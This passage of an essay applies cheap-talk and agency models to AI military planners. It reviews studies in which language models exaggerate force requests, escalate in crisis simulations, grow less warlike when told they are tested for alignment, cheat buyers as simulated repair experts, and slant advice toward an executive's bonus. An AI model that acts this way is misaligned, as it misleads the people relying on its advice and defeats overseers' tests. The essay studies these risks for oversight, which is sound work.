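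They are also wary of the phrase "best military advice", which recent chairmen have used to describe their job. "Best" implies there is only one answer, and a civilian can hear it as a threat because the advice may leak if she rejects it. James Golby and Mara Karlin raise the same objection in the title of a 2018 article, *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians*.

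Davis (2021), in *War as an Internal Information Problem*, an early draft, adds a cheap-talk adviser to a model of how wars start. Two countries are bargaining over something worth 1, and a war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.1. As a numerical example, suppose the leader's army is strong (a 60 percent chance of winning), middling (40 percent) or hopeless. The rival knows how strong the army is and would accept a share of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 respectively. The leader makes a single offer and has to rely on an intelligence agency that values victory 1.6 times as much as she does.

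If the army is hopeless, the agency tells the leader so, because it doesn't want to lose a war either. If the army is middling, the agency reports that it is strong. If she believes this and offers 0.3, the rival will refuse and the agency will get a war, which it values at 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a settlement. The leader knows that "strong" may mean "middling". But as long as a strong army is more likely than a middling one, the low offer is still her best choice, so there is a war whenever the army is middling. An agency that shared her preferences could report truthfully, and there would be no war.

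Davis assumes that the rival knows more about the leader's army than she does, which he admits is implausible. He calls his own example, the Trump administration, speculative. In 2009 the main question was how large a force to send, not what to offer the Taliban, so only the first half of the model applies, in which an adviser who wants to fight does not distinguish among the cases where fighting is attractive to him. The model also depends on the adviser and the leader having different interests. If the agency honestly overrated a middling army, the same war would follow, and the leader couldn't prevent it by appointing people who shared her aims.

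### What a planner may lack

Officers have a reason to be careful because they can lose their jobs. Jones warned Mullen that he would recommend firing either Mullen or Petraeus, and in June 2010 Obama removed McChrystal over disrespectful remarks by the general and his staff. Neither the warning nor the removal punished an inaccurate estimate, which would have been much harder to prove. But the threat of dismissal gave the president leverage over his advisers that a commander doesn't have over a planner.

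Officers also swear an oath to the Constitution. Before Congress confirms the most senior ones, they promise under oath to give it their personal opinion if it asks. Congress can therefore hear from a general whose advice the president rejected. The same promise from a planner would be of little use to Congress, because the planner would face no penalty for breaking it.

Unlike a planner, a general who asks for too few troops may lose soldiers he knows, and he might be killed himself. This danger gives him a strong reason to get the number right, but it also gives him a reason to ask for more than he needs, since a surplus mostly burdens other commands.

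The most useful safeguard in 2009 was a colleague who disagreed. American law entitles each member of the Joint Chiefs to give the president his own advice, and the chairman must submit it along with his own. When Mullen told Cartwright that the Pentagon would not be providing the hybrid option, Cartwright answered that he was not in the business of withholding options. Woodward describes the period that followed as one of the worst of Cartwright's 38-year career. The president learned of the option because a senior officer knew enough to design it, had a legal right to offer it and was willing to defy his chairman. If a planner leaves an option off its list, there may be nobody who is able, entitled and willing to offer it.

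## Language models as biased advisers in cheap-talk tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true state and sets the adviser's bias, so the experimenter can measure how much the adviser reveals. Nobody can say how far the generals' troop request for Afghanistan was from the truth, because nobody knows how many troops the war needed.

### People reveal more than equilibrium allows

Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model on people in 2006. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues recount, senders conveyed less information when their interests were further from the receiver's, as the theory predicts, but they often conveyed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows. Minozzi and Woon's decision-makers also learned more from one adviser than the theory predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim survey related experiments in a 2020 review.

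One possible explanation, which Kawagoe and Takizawa examined in 2009, is that people reason only a few steps ahead. A planner might ask for the force it wants, or add its bias twice because it expects the commander to subtract it once. Neither rule is part of an equilibrium, but under either one, different needs produce different requests, so a commander who knew how many steps ahead the planner had reasoned could work out the need exactly.

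### Eight language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the planner's place. In each prompt, they gave the model the state to six decimal places, the size of its bias and each side's goals, and asked for one short message. The biases were equivalent to 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 battalions. In some prompts they used neutral wording, in some they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in some they stressed honesty.

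The researchers fixed this design for four models before they collected any data. They later added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The eight models sent 39,569 messages. Software took the commander's place. To estimate the need from each message, it first learned how the same model's other messages related to the truth, much as a commander might learn from past cases.

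The table compares the information in the messages with that in the most informative equilibrium. A score of 1 means a message reveals which half-battalion band the need falls in, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

| Bias (battalions) | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
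| 0.1 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.4 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.8 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 1.2 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

Like people, the models revealed less as their bias grew, but still far more than equilibrium allows. They mostly reported the number of battalions needed plus their bias. At a bias of 0.1 battalions, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.02 battalions of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

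A planner would send these messages if it expected the commander to believe them. They overstated the need, so they were not honest in the ordinary sense, but anyone who knew the rule could correct for the exaggeration.

### Able to state the ranges, but not using them

In a further test, the researchers told each model how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. No model used the ranges without this hint. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. The other two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

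A model can state the right ranges without having worked them out, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in its training data. To check this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models an impossible number of ranges, two more than the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated a true range in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests it was sometimes computing the answer. No other model did so in more than 2 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success might have come from applying a formula to whatever number it received.

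Misunderstanding the game doesn't explain why the reasoning models avoided the ranges. When asked separately which force each side would prefer, they answered correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the other models.

A better explanation is that vagueness would have increased the models' own losses, since the software could learn to subtract a constant exaggeration. At the largest bias, reporting ranges would have raised the planner's own loss from 0.0144 to 0.0496. The hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

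Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore stress that their results don't show how the models would behave in settings that reward vagueness. Erlei and Meub's simulated repair market tests this more closely, because an expert there can profit by misleading a buyer.

The prompts also stated each model's bias, whereas a planner that had acquired a bias in training would have no such instruction. It might overestimate the need itself, rather than exaggerate an accurate estimate. The commander would see the same figure either way, but a planner with the wrong estimate would also use it elsewhere in the plan, for example when choosing how much fuel to send.

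### An error in reading the messages

The first analysis misrepresented the reasoning models because the software treated the first number in each message as a value on the 0-to-1 scale. This worked when a message gave a single plain number, but the hint led models to mix formats. The software recorded "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51.

At a bias of 0.1 battalions, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium ranges correctly in 80 percent of its messages, but the software detected only two ranges and gave the messages an information score of 0.17. When the researchers made the software treat labels, ranges and single figures separately, it detected six ranges and gave a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value. They also corrected a formula that could never count more than two ranges.

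The researchers found the mistake by reading the messages and checking whether each stated range was one of the correct ones. It had not shown up in the statistics. An army that used software to learn a planner's habits could make a similar error if some reports said "six battalions" and others said "option six".

### What the commander gains or loses

If a planner reports the way these models do, a commander who knows the planner's bias, b, exactly can subtract it from the reported figure and lose nothing. A commander who takes the figure at face value loses b², the same as under full delegation. For a bias of 1.2 battalions (b = 0.12), that loss is 0.0144.

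Suppose instead that the commander's estimate of the bias is wrong by e. Away from the ends of the scale, she sends e battalions too many or too few, and her loss is e². At a bias of 1.2, she does better than in the equilibrium if her estimate is within 1.9 battalions of the true bias. If it is wrong by more than 2.9 battalions, she would do better to ignore the planner.

A correction can also do more harm than good. If a planner asks for 1.2 battalions too few and she subtracts another 1.2, she sends 2.4 too few. Her loss is 0.0576, four times the loss from sending what the planner asked for. Subtracting 1.2 is better than accepting the request unchanged only if the planner's true bias is above 0.6 battalions.

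If the bias varies from mission to mission in a way she can't predict, even the right average correction leaves an error. Her expected loss is then

expected loss = e² + variance of the bias

where e is the error in her estimate of the average. With a standard deviation of 1.2 battalions, she loses 0.0144 even if she knows the average exactly. An unstable bias can therefore cost her as much as a constant one that she ignores.

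These figures are for a planner that doesn't adapt to her corrections. In the tests, each model sent its message without seeing any response. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Condorelli and Furlan, who used reinforcement learning to train agents in the game and found that the agents tended to reveal less as the bias grew. A planner trained on commanders' reactions might also do something more complicated than add a constant.

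### Leanings in simulated crises

A commander would have to infer a real planner's bias from its recommendations, because nobody assigns that bias in a prompt. The closest evidence comes from simulated international crises, where researchers compare how readily language models threaten or use force.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built one such test with the data company Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses, and put them to seven models.

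The models differed by a statistically significant amount only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B were the most likely to recommend force, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the least likely. A larger version of Llama 3.1 recommended it much less often than the 8B version. A later version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory models. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models, so the rankings are a poor guide to how a planner bought in 2026 would behave.

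The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the original seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models in the enlarged test recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The pattern could come from the models' training data, which would contain many accounts of American and British military action, but the benchmark can't establish the cause.

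The available options also affected what the models recommended. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the alternative was to do nothing, but when it could recommend threatening force instead, it usually did. The models were also less likely to recommend a large intervention when a smaller one was available. A planner's leaning can therefore depend on who chooses the options, just as leaving out the hybrid option in 2009 would have favoured the larger force.

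None of these results measures b, because the scenarios, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, have no objectively correct answers. If one model recommends force and another doesn't, they can't both be giving the same commander the best advice, but the comparison doesn't show which is wrong or whether both are.

### Comparisons with people

Experts' answers could serve as a substitute for the truth, though experts have leanings of their own. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

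Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which American officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. In one exercise, Army strategists responding to a Chinese cyberattack settled on a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Yet GPT-4o was one of the least escalatory models in the CSIS benchmark, so even the mildest model available may be more aggressive than a commander's own staff.

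Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the strategists had seen the machine's answer before they wrote their own. In the other exercise, a team adopted a plan from Donovan that ignored resource limits. The players realised after half an hour that the plan was flawed, but one still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is the automation bias that Pfaff describes.

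Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in four simulations, including a US–China trade and security crisis and a dispute over Greenland. The models and students chose from the same short lists of actions. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

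Agreement in the second round was about what random picks would produce, given three to six options per question. This doesn't show that the models chose randomly or wrongly, because the students weren't experts and two groups of students might also have disagreed. It does suggest that how closely a model matches people at the start of a crisis doesn't reliably predict what it will recommend later.

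The models' explanations in these simulations were milder than their actions. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students did, but the explanations focused mainly on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little about how to defeat an adversary. A commander who read only the explanations could underestimate how far the planner would escalate.

### How easily the leanings change

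Four studies each varied the conditions under which the same model answered, and three also show how much small changes in wording or settings can matter.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war. The models answered 12,800 times, covering every combination of high and low casualties, costs, public support and chances of success. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

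In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in its final move against a rival without nuclear weapons. Some models had refused to discuss a strike when asked directly, so he presented the scenario as a board game. A launch guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was certain to win without it. He gave the models the same scenarios in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

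Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame between eight simulated countries, all played by the small model Mistral-7B. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and tried adding short instructions. In Payne's experiment, three models played leaders, not advisers, in 21 simulated nuclear crises, some of which had deadlines.

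| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying it was a test | Average of 20 | Willingness to start a war, out of 100 | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| English to Japanese | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches when certain to win anyway | 40% | 0% |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 53% | 13% |
| English to French | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | 53% | 100% |
| English to Japanese | GPT-5.2 | Same | 100% | 97% |
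| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | Mistral-7B | Average escalation score | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | Mistral-7B | Same | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Deadline added | GPT-5.2 | Games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently leaned towards launching, recommending it in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and every version of Touchent's game. But the game rewarded only winning, and these models may have treated it as a game. GPT-5.2 looked passive in Payne's open-ended crises but became calculating and hawkish when a deadline meant that it would otherwise lose. Its high launch rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

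Other leanings changed for reasons that a commander would be unlikely to check. Touchent found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When an English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. An officer who asked for a fuller explanation of a plan might therefore get a different plan.

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature because a short instruction can cut escalation by more than half. But this sensitivity also means that the planner's leaning depends on whoever writes its instructions, which a commander may never see. Their score also measures only how much the model escalated, so a planner told to de-escalate could score well and still send too few battalions to hold a town.

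Chupilkin's results are the most troubling for measuring a planner's bias in tests. With the sentence, all 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (both released in 2026), became less willing to start a war, by between 5 and 27 points. The probability of success had the largest effect on answers in 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12 models once it was included. This shift occurred mainly because success and public support mattered less, not because the models gave civilians clearly more weight.

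Subtracting a constant can't correct for that kind of change. Suppose a planner's requests exactly match each mission's needs during tests but are 50% higher in the field. It would then request three battalions for a mission that needs two and nine for a mission that needs six. The excess is one battalion in the first case and three in the second, and a commander who had relied on the tests would correct neither.

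A commander learns as little from a planner that always advises against an attack as from one that always recommends it. With the extra sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average willingness fell from 26.8 to 0.06, so it gave almost the same answer whatever the facts were.

Chupilkin doesn't claim that any model was deceiving him. His scenarios were also bare lists of forecasts, and a real test would seldom be so easy to recognize. Still, an army would need to check whether its planner's recommendations change when the planner can detect that it is being tested.

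### Measuring b directly

An army could estimate b by testing its own planner on missions with known needs, as researchers tested the repair shops. If the excess of requests over needs has a standard deviation of one battalion, 100 missions would usually establish the average excess to within 0.2 battalions. The results would also show whether the excess grows with the need.

The commander could benefit from a much rougher estimate of the bias. If tests under many different prompts put it between 0.4 and 2 battalions, she could subtract 1.2 and never be wrong by more than 0.8. Her loss would be at most 0.0064. If the range ran from −1.2 to 1.2, she should subtract nothing.

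None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here measured force requests in this way. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends routine testing and auditing of models before governments deploy them. The army would have to repeat its tests for each new version of the planner, with the same instructions, language and menus that officers use. Even then, it would have to assume that real missions resembled the simulated ones.

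### Whether models built for people fit AI

Economists developed most agency models to explain the behaviour of people and firms, so it is unclear whether they apply to AI systems. The cheap-talk equilibrium doesn't reliably predict what an adviser will say, whether the adviser is a person or a language model. No language model in the cheap-talk test used the equilibrium ranges without a hint, but people don't follow the equilibrium closely either, and they depart from it in the same direction. The formula for the commander's loss applies more widely, because it requires only a rule linking the planner's figure to the need, whatever produced that rule.

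A more serious problem is that agency models usually assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect the harm to come from actions nobody foresaw. A commander who limits a planner to 8.8 battalions is not protected if she doesn't know it can also redirect another front's fuel.

Economists can model a principal who overlooks some of the agent's options, but the result then follows almost directly from the assumption. If the planner gains from a harmful action that the principal has overlooked, the planner will take it. She can't use the model to find out what she has overlooked. This weakness matters much more when the planner writes whole campaign plans or issues orders itself than when it only recommends a number of battalions, because then she knows all the possible answers.

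Agency models rarely give the agent greater reasoning ability than the principal. In a standard cheap-talk model, the planner has better information, but the commander draws the right conclusion from every message. A highly capable planner might persuade her with arguments she can't follow, or even change what she wants, but the model includes neither possibility. Some models do allow for limited reasoning. Kartik's, for example, includes credulous listeners, and credulity doesn't always leave the commander worse off.

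Many results, such as those on liability, depend on enforceable payments or penalties, which are difficult to impose on a planner. Cheap talk avoids this problem because it needs no contract. Developers might instead shape the planner's aims directly through training. That would be better than a contract if it worked reliably, but training can instil the wrong aim, as in the coin experiment.

Small changes in assumptions can also reverse a result. Deimen and Szalay, for example, reversed Dessein's result by letting the expert choose what to learn. So no general theorem about agents can settle whether to trust an AI planner. A commander can still use the economic models to work out which facts would change her decision, such as whether the planner also directs reconnaissance, and then try to establish them.

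Finally, most of the models measure the loss from one decision or a short series of them. A planner that obtained slightly more force than it should on every front could end up directing a large part of the army, even if no single decision looked serious. The battalion formula would treat each excess as a small error and omit anything the planner might later do with the combined force. The commander could limit the total force under the planner's direction, but she would need grounds other than the formula for setting the limit.

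## Language models as experts in simulated service markets

In the cheap-talk test, the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A simulated repair market is a harder test of honesty, because an expert there can earn more by cheating and the buyer cannot undo it.

Erlei and Meub simulated a credence goods market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Copies of the model played all four experts and all four buyers, with the same values and costs as the laboratory version. They varied the safeguard (none, verifiability or liability) and the objective in each expert's prompt. Some experts had no stated objective. The others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two payoffs combined. Erlei and Meub ran 50 separate one-round markets for each combination of safeguard and objective.

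Each expert posted its prices, learned what was wrong with all four buyers, and chose a repair and a bill for each of them before it knew which buyers would come. The results therefore show what the experts intended to do even where no buyer came.

### A single visit

Without safeguards, experts given either no objective or a selfish one always intended to do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. Those with no objective charged an average of 5 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, an honest expert earns 3 on a minor problem and 2 on a major one, while an expert that cheats earns 6 every time. The payoffs in the rules were enough to make the model plan to cheat, even without an instruction to be selfish.

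Instructing the experts to value fairness or the combined payoff removed most of the cheating. But buyers could not see the instruction, and they avoided the fair experts as well as the selfish ones. The fair experts charged about 4 and 8, so a buyer who trusted them would have kept about 4 on average, compared with 1.6 for staying out. Only the experts that maximised the combined payoff attracted buyers, and they charged about 2 and 6, which at best covered their costs.

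Under liability, every buyer entered the market, whatever the experts' objective. Experts with no objective or a selfish one still overcharged, billing 8 for either repair, which left the buyer with 2 and the expert with 4 on average. In theory, competition should have pushed the price down to 5. People also overcharge under liability, though less uniformly. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) found that about 60 percent of human experts exaggerated a mild problem when they saw one.

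### Sixteen rounds and a reputation

Erlei and Meub also let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. They left out liability, since it had already solved the problem of participation. In some markets the experts' labels changed every round. In others the labels stayed the same, so a buyer could avoid an expert that had cheated her. In theory, fixed labels should make no difference. Everyone knows that round 16 is the last, so buyers expect cheating in it whatever happened earlier. An expert therefore has no reason to protect its reputation in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

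Prices fell over the first few rounds and most buyers began to trade, but the experts' behaviour hardly changed. Without safeguards, selfish experts undertreated every major problem, whether or not buyers could recognise them. Among experts with no objective, recognition reduced undertreatment from 99.8 to 87 percent.

Buyers' and experts' incomes changed much more than behaviour did, and in opposite directions. The table gives the total income of the four buyers and of the four experts over 16 rounds, and the average income of the whole market per round.

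| Experts' objective | Buyers can recognise experts | Buyers' income | Experts' income | Market income per round | The same at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | No | 160 | 84 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| Selfish | Yes | 55 | 100 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| None stated | No | 103 | 131 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| None stated | Yes | 184 | 139 | 20.2 | 12.7 |

The experts' behaviour can't account for how much buyers' incomes differed between the anonymous markets and those with reputations. With reputations, income was two-thirds lower for the selfish experts' buyers and almost 80 percent higher for the other experts' buyers. When an expert always does the cheap repair, a trade creates 3 on average, because the repair is worth 5 on average and costs 2. The price only affects how the buyer and expert split that gain. Even if every buyer had traded, the market would have made about 12 per round. The selfish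 experts' anonymous market made 15.2, although buyers stayed out a third of the time. This required about 69 percent of the buyers who traded to have a minor problem, compared with 47 percent in the market with reputations.

The last column is therefore calculated from the published rates of trade and treatment, but with half of the problems being major, as expected under the rules. Reputation then helps a little in both cases. This correction is rough, since buyers might have traded more or less often with a different mix of problems, but it suggests that the reversal was due more to the random draw of problems than to reputation.

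Verifiability had a similarly limited effect. It lowered the average price paid from between 3.9 and 4.7 to between 2.7 and 2.9 but didn't improve the repairs. Language models with no objective or a selfish one undertreated at least 97 percent of major problems. In the same competitive market, human experts undertreated 53 percent, or 36 percent when buyers could also recognise individual experts.

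The objectives the experts were given mattered far more than either safeguard. Experts instructed to value fairness undertreated fewer than 5 percent of major problems. They overtreated between 25 and 39 percent of minor ones, probably because a buyer with a minor problem gains more than the expert does, and an unnecessary repair narrows the gap. Experts instructed to maximise the combined payoff undertreated between 3 and 13 percent of major problems. Without verifiability they also lost money on average, which a real business could not sustain.

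### Buyers who watched the price

The same model acted as both buyers and experts, and the buyers had answered questions showing that they understood the rules. Their choices can be seen in the one-round markets with verifiability, where an expert has a reason to favour the repair with the larger markup. The table compares the posted prices with what a buyer would have kept, on average, given how the experts intended to treat her.

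| Experts' objective | Average prices (cheap, expensive) | What the buyer would keep | Buyers who traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 4, 7 | 1 | All |
| Selfish | 5, 9 | 0 | None |
| Fairness | 6, 8 | 3 | None |
| Combined payoff | 2, 3 | 7.5 | All |

Staying out was worth 1.6 to a buyer. All the buyers went to experts whose markups gave an incentive to undertreat, and none went to the fair experts, who would have left them with almost twice as much as staying out. The simplest rule that fits all four rows is that a buyer trades when the cheap repair costs 4 or less. Erlei and Meub draw the same conclusion from the longer games, where buyers responded to price levels and not to the incentives those prices gave experts.

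Experience did not reliably correct this, even though each buyer could see its own past payoffs and the prompts included hints about the trade-offs. Buyers in the lucky markets had little reason to leave. But buyers who could recognise the selfish experts still traded 78 percent of the time, although they averaged 0.87 per round, little more than half of what they would have got by staying out.

Model buyers also tended to choose the same expert. In the markets without safeguards, an expert with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about one and a half among people.

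### Markets that mix people and models

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the one-round market with people as well as models. The model was the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, about 300 people acted as experts and about 300 as buyers, for real money. In another, human buyers faced model experts instructed to maximise the expert's payoff, which went to a human owner. In a third, models played every role.

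The table shows each market's income as a share of the most it could have made, including what buyers get by staying out.

| Safeguard | People only | Human buyers, model experts | Models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37–38% | 27% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% | 27% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% | 100% |

Without liability, no model buyer approached a model expert in any of the simulations, so the 27 percent is what four buyers earn by not trading. They stayed away even when experts that maximised the combined payoff posted equal markups and would have treated them honestly. Claude's buyers were too suspicious to trade, whereas GPT-5.1's had trusted low prices too much. With liability, every model buyer traded, while about a fifth of human buyers still refused.

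Without liability, people did better than the models because they trusted each other more and that trust was mostly justified. Two-thirds of human buyers approached a human expert when there were no safeguards, compared with 44 to 50 percent who approached a model. About 30 percent of the human experts intended to cheat at least one buyer, while the selfish model intended to cheat whenever the rules allowed it.

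The experts' owners still gained from using the model. Without safeguards, the four buyers together earned between 4.5 and 8.9 less than in the human market, and the experts earned between 1.2 and 6.0 more. The amounts varied with whether the model's prompt also contained 300 decisions from an earlier market, and whether people or models had made those decisions.

When the prompt included human decisions, the model copied the human habit of equal markups under verifiability. It charged 4 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, earning 2 from either. Two-thirds of human buyers approached it, the same share as approached human experts. It then did the cheap repair every time, even for buyers who needed the expensive one. Buyers who judged it by its incentives, as the theory recommends, would have wrongly expected honesty.

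### An objective the buyer can see

Erlei then let human experts decide whether to delegate their pricing and repair decisions to the model, and a large majority did. More of them delegated when they could also choose the model's objective. The most popular objectives were their own payoff and the combined payoff, and about a fifth chose fairness.

The researcher showed some of the 610 human buyers which objective each expert had chosen and hid it from the rest. With no other safeguard, disclosure cut the share of buyers choosing models that worked for the expert alone from 53 to 11 percent and raised the share choosing models that maximised the combined payoff from 20 to 58 percent. Human experts who had kept the decision for themselves also lost customers. The market's income rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum, a large gain but smaller than the one from liability.

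Experts had a reason to hide the models' objectives. They earned most, 1.9 each, when every model was selfish and buyers didn't know it, compared with 1.5 when experts chose the objectives and buyers could see them. Disclosure worked because the experimenter guaranteed it was true. Erlei points out that, without regulation, such a statement would probably be cheap talk, since every expert would claim to care about the buyer.

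An accurate statement of an expert's objective can also give the buyer less protection than it seems to. In the simulations with models only, the experts that maximised the combined payoff were honest under verifiability, but under liability they overcharged 92 percent of the time. Overcharging moves money from the buyer to the expert, so it leaves the combined payoff unchanged. A planner instructed to maximise the whole army's success could likewise mislead one commander about her own front if doing so freed battalions for another.

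### Why these experts cheated

The models in the cheap-talk test revealed nearly everything, while the experts in these markets cheated almost whenever they could. The most likely explanation is that cheating was profitable only in the markets. A market expert that billed 8 for a repair costing 2 kept the difference, whereas the software in the cheap-talk test subtracted a sender's exaggeration.

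The two sets of results may also be more similar than they look. The cheap-talk models may have been pursuing their own payoff too, using a method that works on a trusting commander but failed on a listener who had learned their habits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues write that they would next run an experiment that rewards vagueness.

This explanation is an interpretation, and no experiment has isolated it. That would require giving the same models the same task and changing only whether deception is rewarded. The existing studies also differ in their models and prompts. The market prompts told the model to stay in character, find a strategy and plan ahead, whereas the cheap-talk prompts asked for one short message. Market experts also cheated mainly through what they did and what they billed, and a model that avoids stating falsehoods may still be willing to do a poor repair.

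One result counts against the explanation that experts follow their financial incentives. The Claude expert with equal markups undertreated its buyers even though it gained nothing by doing so. Its instructions may have led it to treat buyers as opponents, or it may have misjudged its own interest.

*Read, Then Shade?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave small models a picture of a scale and a prompt stating how they would be paid, then had them report a position on the scale to a receiver with a fixed response. The stated payment shifted their reports. However, only four models passed the initial screening, two of those often misread the pictures, and most of the evidence for a shift beyond misreading comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Because the receiver never adapted, the experiment can't show whether a model's reports become more honest when the receiver learns to correct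 for the shift.

### From repairs to battle plans

Each of the two main market studies tested one model, and developers have since replaced both models. The two models made similar choices about cheating as experts but behaved very differently as buyers, so a planner built on a newer model could behave differently from either.

The instructions may have encouraged the cheating. A model told to pretend to be a player in a game, with opponents called "Player B" and no moral language, may treat deceit as part of the game. Erlei's mixed markets partly answer this objection, because the model cheated there even though the prompt said that the choices would affect real people's earnings. But the sums were small, and nobody was hurt. Models might be more careful with soldiers' lives, or less careful where deception is a normal part of the work.

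These experts saved money by choosing the cheap repair, but a military planner doesn't pay for battalions, so the direction of the cheating does not apply to military planning. The tendency of a model with no stated objective to act on whatever payoff the situation offers could still apply.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) provides some evidence of this outside games. It describes models that advanced an executive's bonus in their business advice without treating it as a conflict of interest. In one trial, a company was 30,000 dollars short of the profit target for its chief executive's bonus. The model calculated that ending a research programme would save 75,000 dollars, and gave better near-term returns elsewhere as a reason to end it. A planner that knew a general's promotion depended on taking a town by Friday could slant its advice in the same way, and its reasons might sound entirely military.

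These markets differ from a real planner most in where the objective comes from. In the markets, a single sentence in a prompt could move fraud from nearly every case to nearly none, whereas a planner's bias would most likely come from training. Even the "training" on earlier markets only added data to the prompt. One instruction can easily override another. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) stopped twelve models from steering people towards sponsored products, though it did not work for harmful ones. These results give no reason to expect that a similar sentence would remove a bias that training has built into a model's parameters.

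The results on disclosure have the same limit. A contractor could show an army the planner's written instructions, and the army could check that the fielded system uses them, but neither could read a trained objective this way. The experiment therefore supports making the instructions visible, which would at least expose a planner instructed to favour its maker's drones.

### Using one AI to assess another

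An army with too many plans to check might ask a second AI system to compare them. That system would be in the same position as the language models acting as buyers, and it could make the same mistake.

The force a military plan requests is visible, like a price in a service market. In the earlier example with light and heavy missions, an honest planner was worth 6 to the commander and one that always recommended two battalions was worth 3. An assessor that preferred the smaller request would choose the worse planner. It would be most confident in that choice on missions that need six battalions, where a two-battalion plan loses.

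False evidence, like a request for few battalions, could mislead an AI assessor. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how far product descriptions can manipulate AI systems that recommend products. Descriptions with invented clinical trials and false endorsements by dermatologists worked very well. A planner who cited simulations that nobody had run could have the same success with an AI assessor, and a staff officer reading the assessor's summary might never see the citation.

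Using the same assessor at several headquarters would add a further risk. The language models acting as buyers tended to choose the same expert, so a planner whom the assessor misjudged could advise most of an army.

None of these studies tested an AI system that reviews military plans, so telling such a system to consider the planner's incentives might help. But Erlei and Meub's prompts already explained the payoffs and gave buyers a record of their own results. A better check would be to run simulated missions with known needs and show the assessor plans from several planners, including some the staff has built to cheat. The staff could then count how often the assessor chooses a cheating planner because its plan appears to need few resources.
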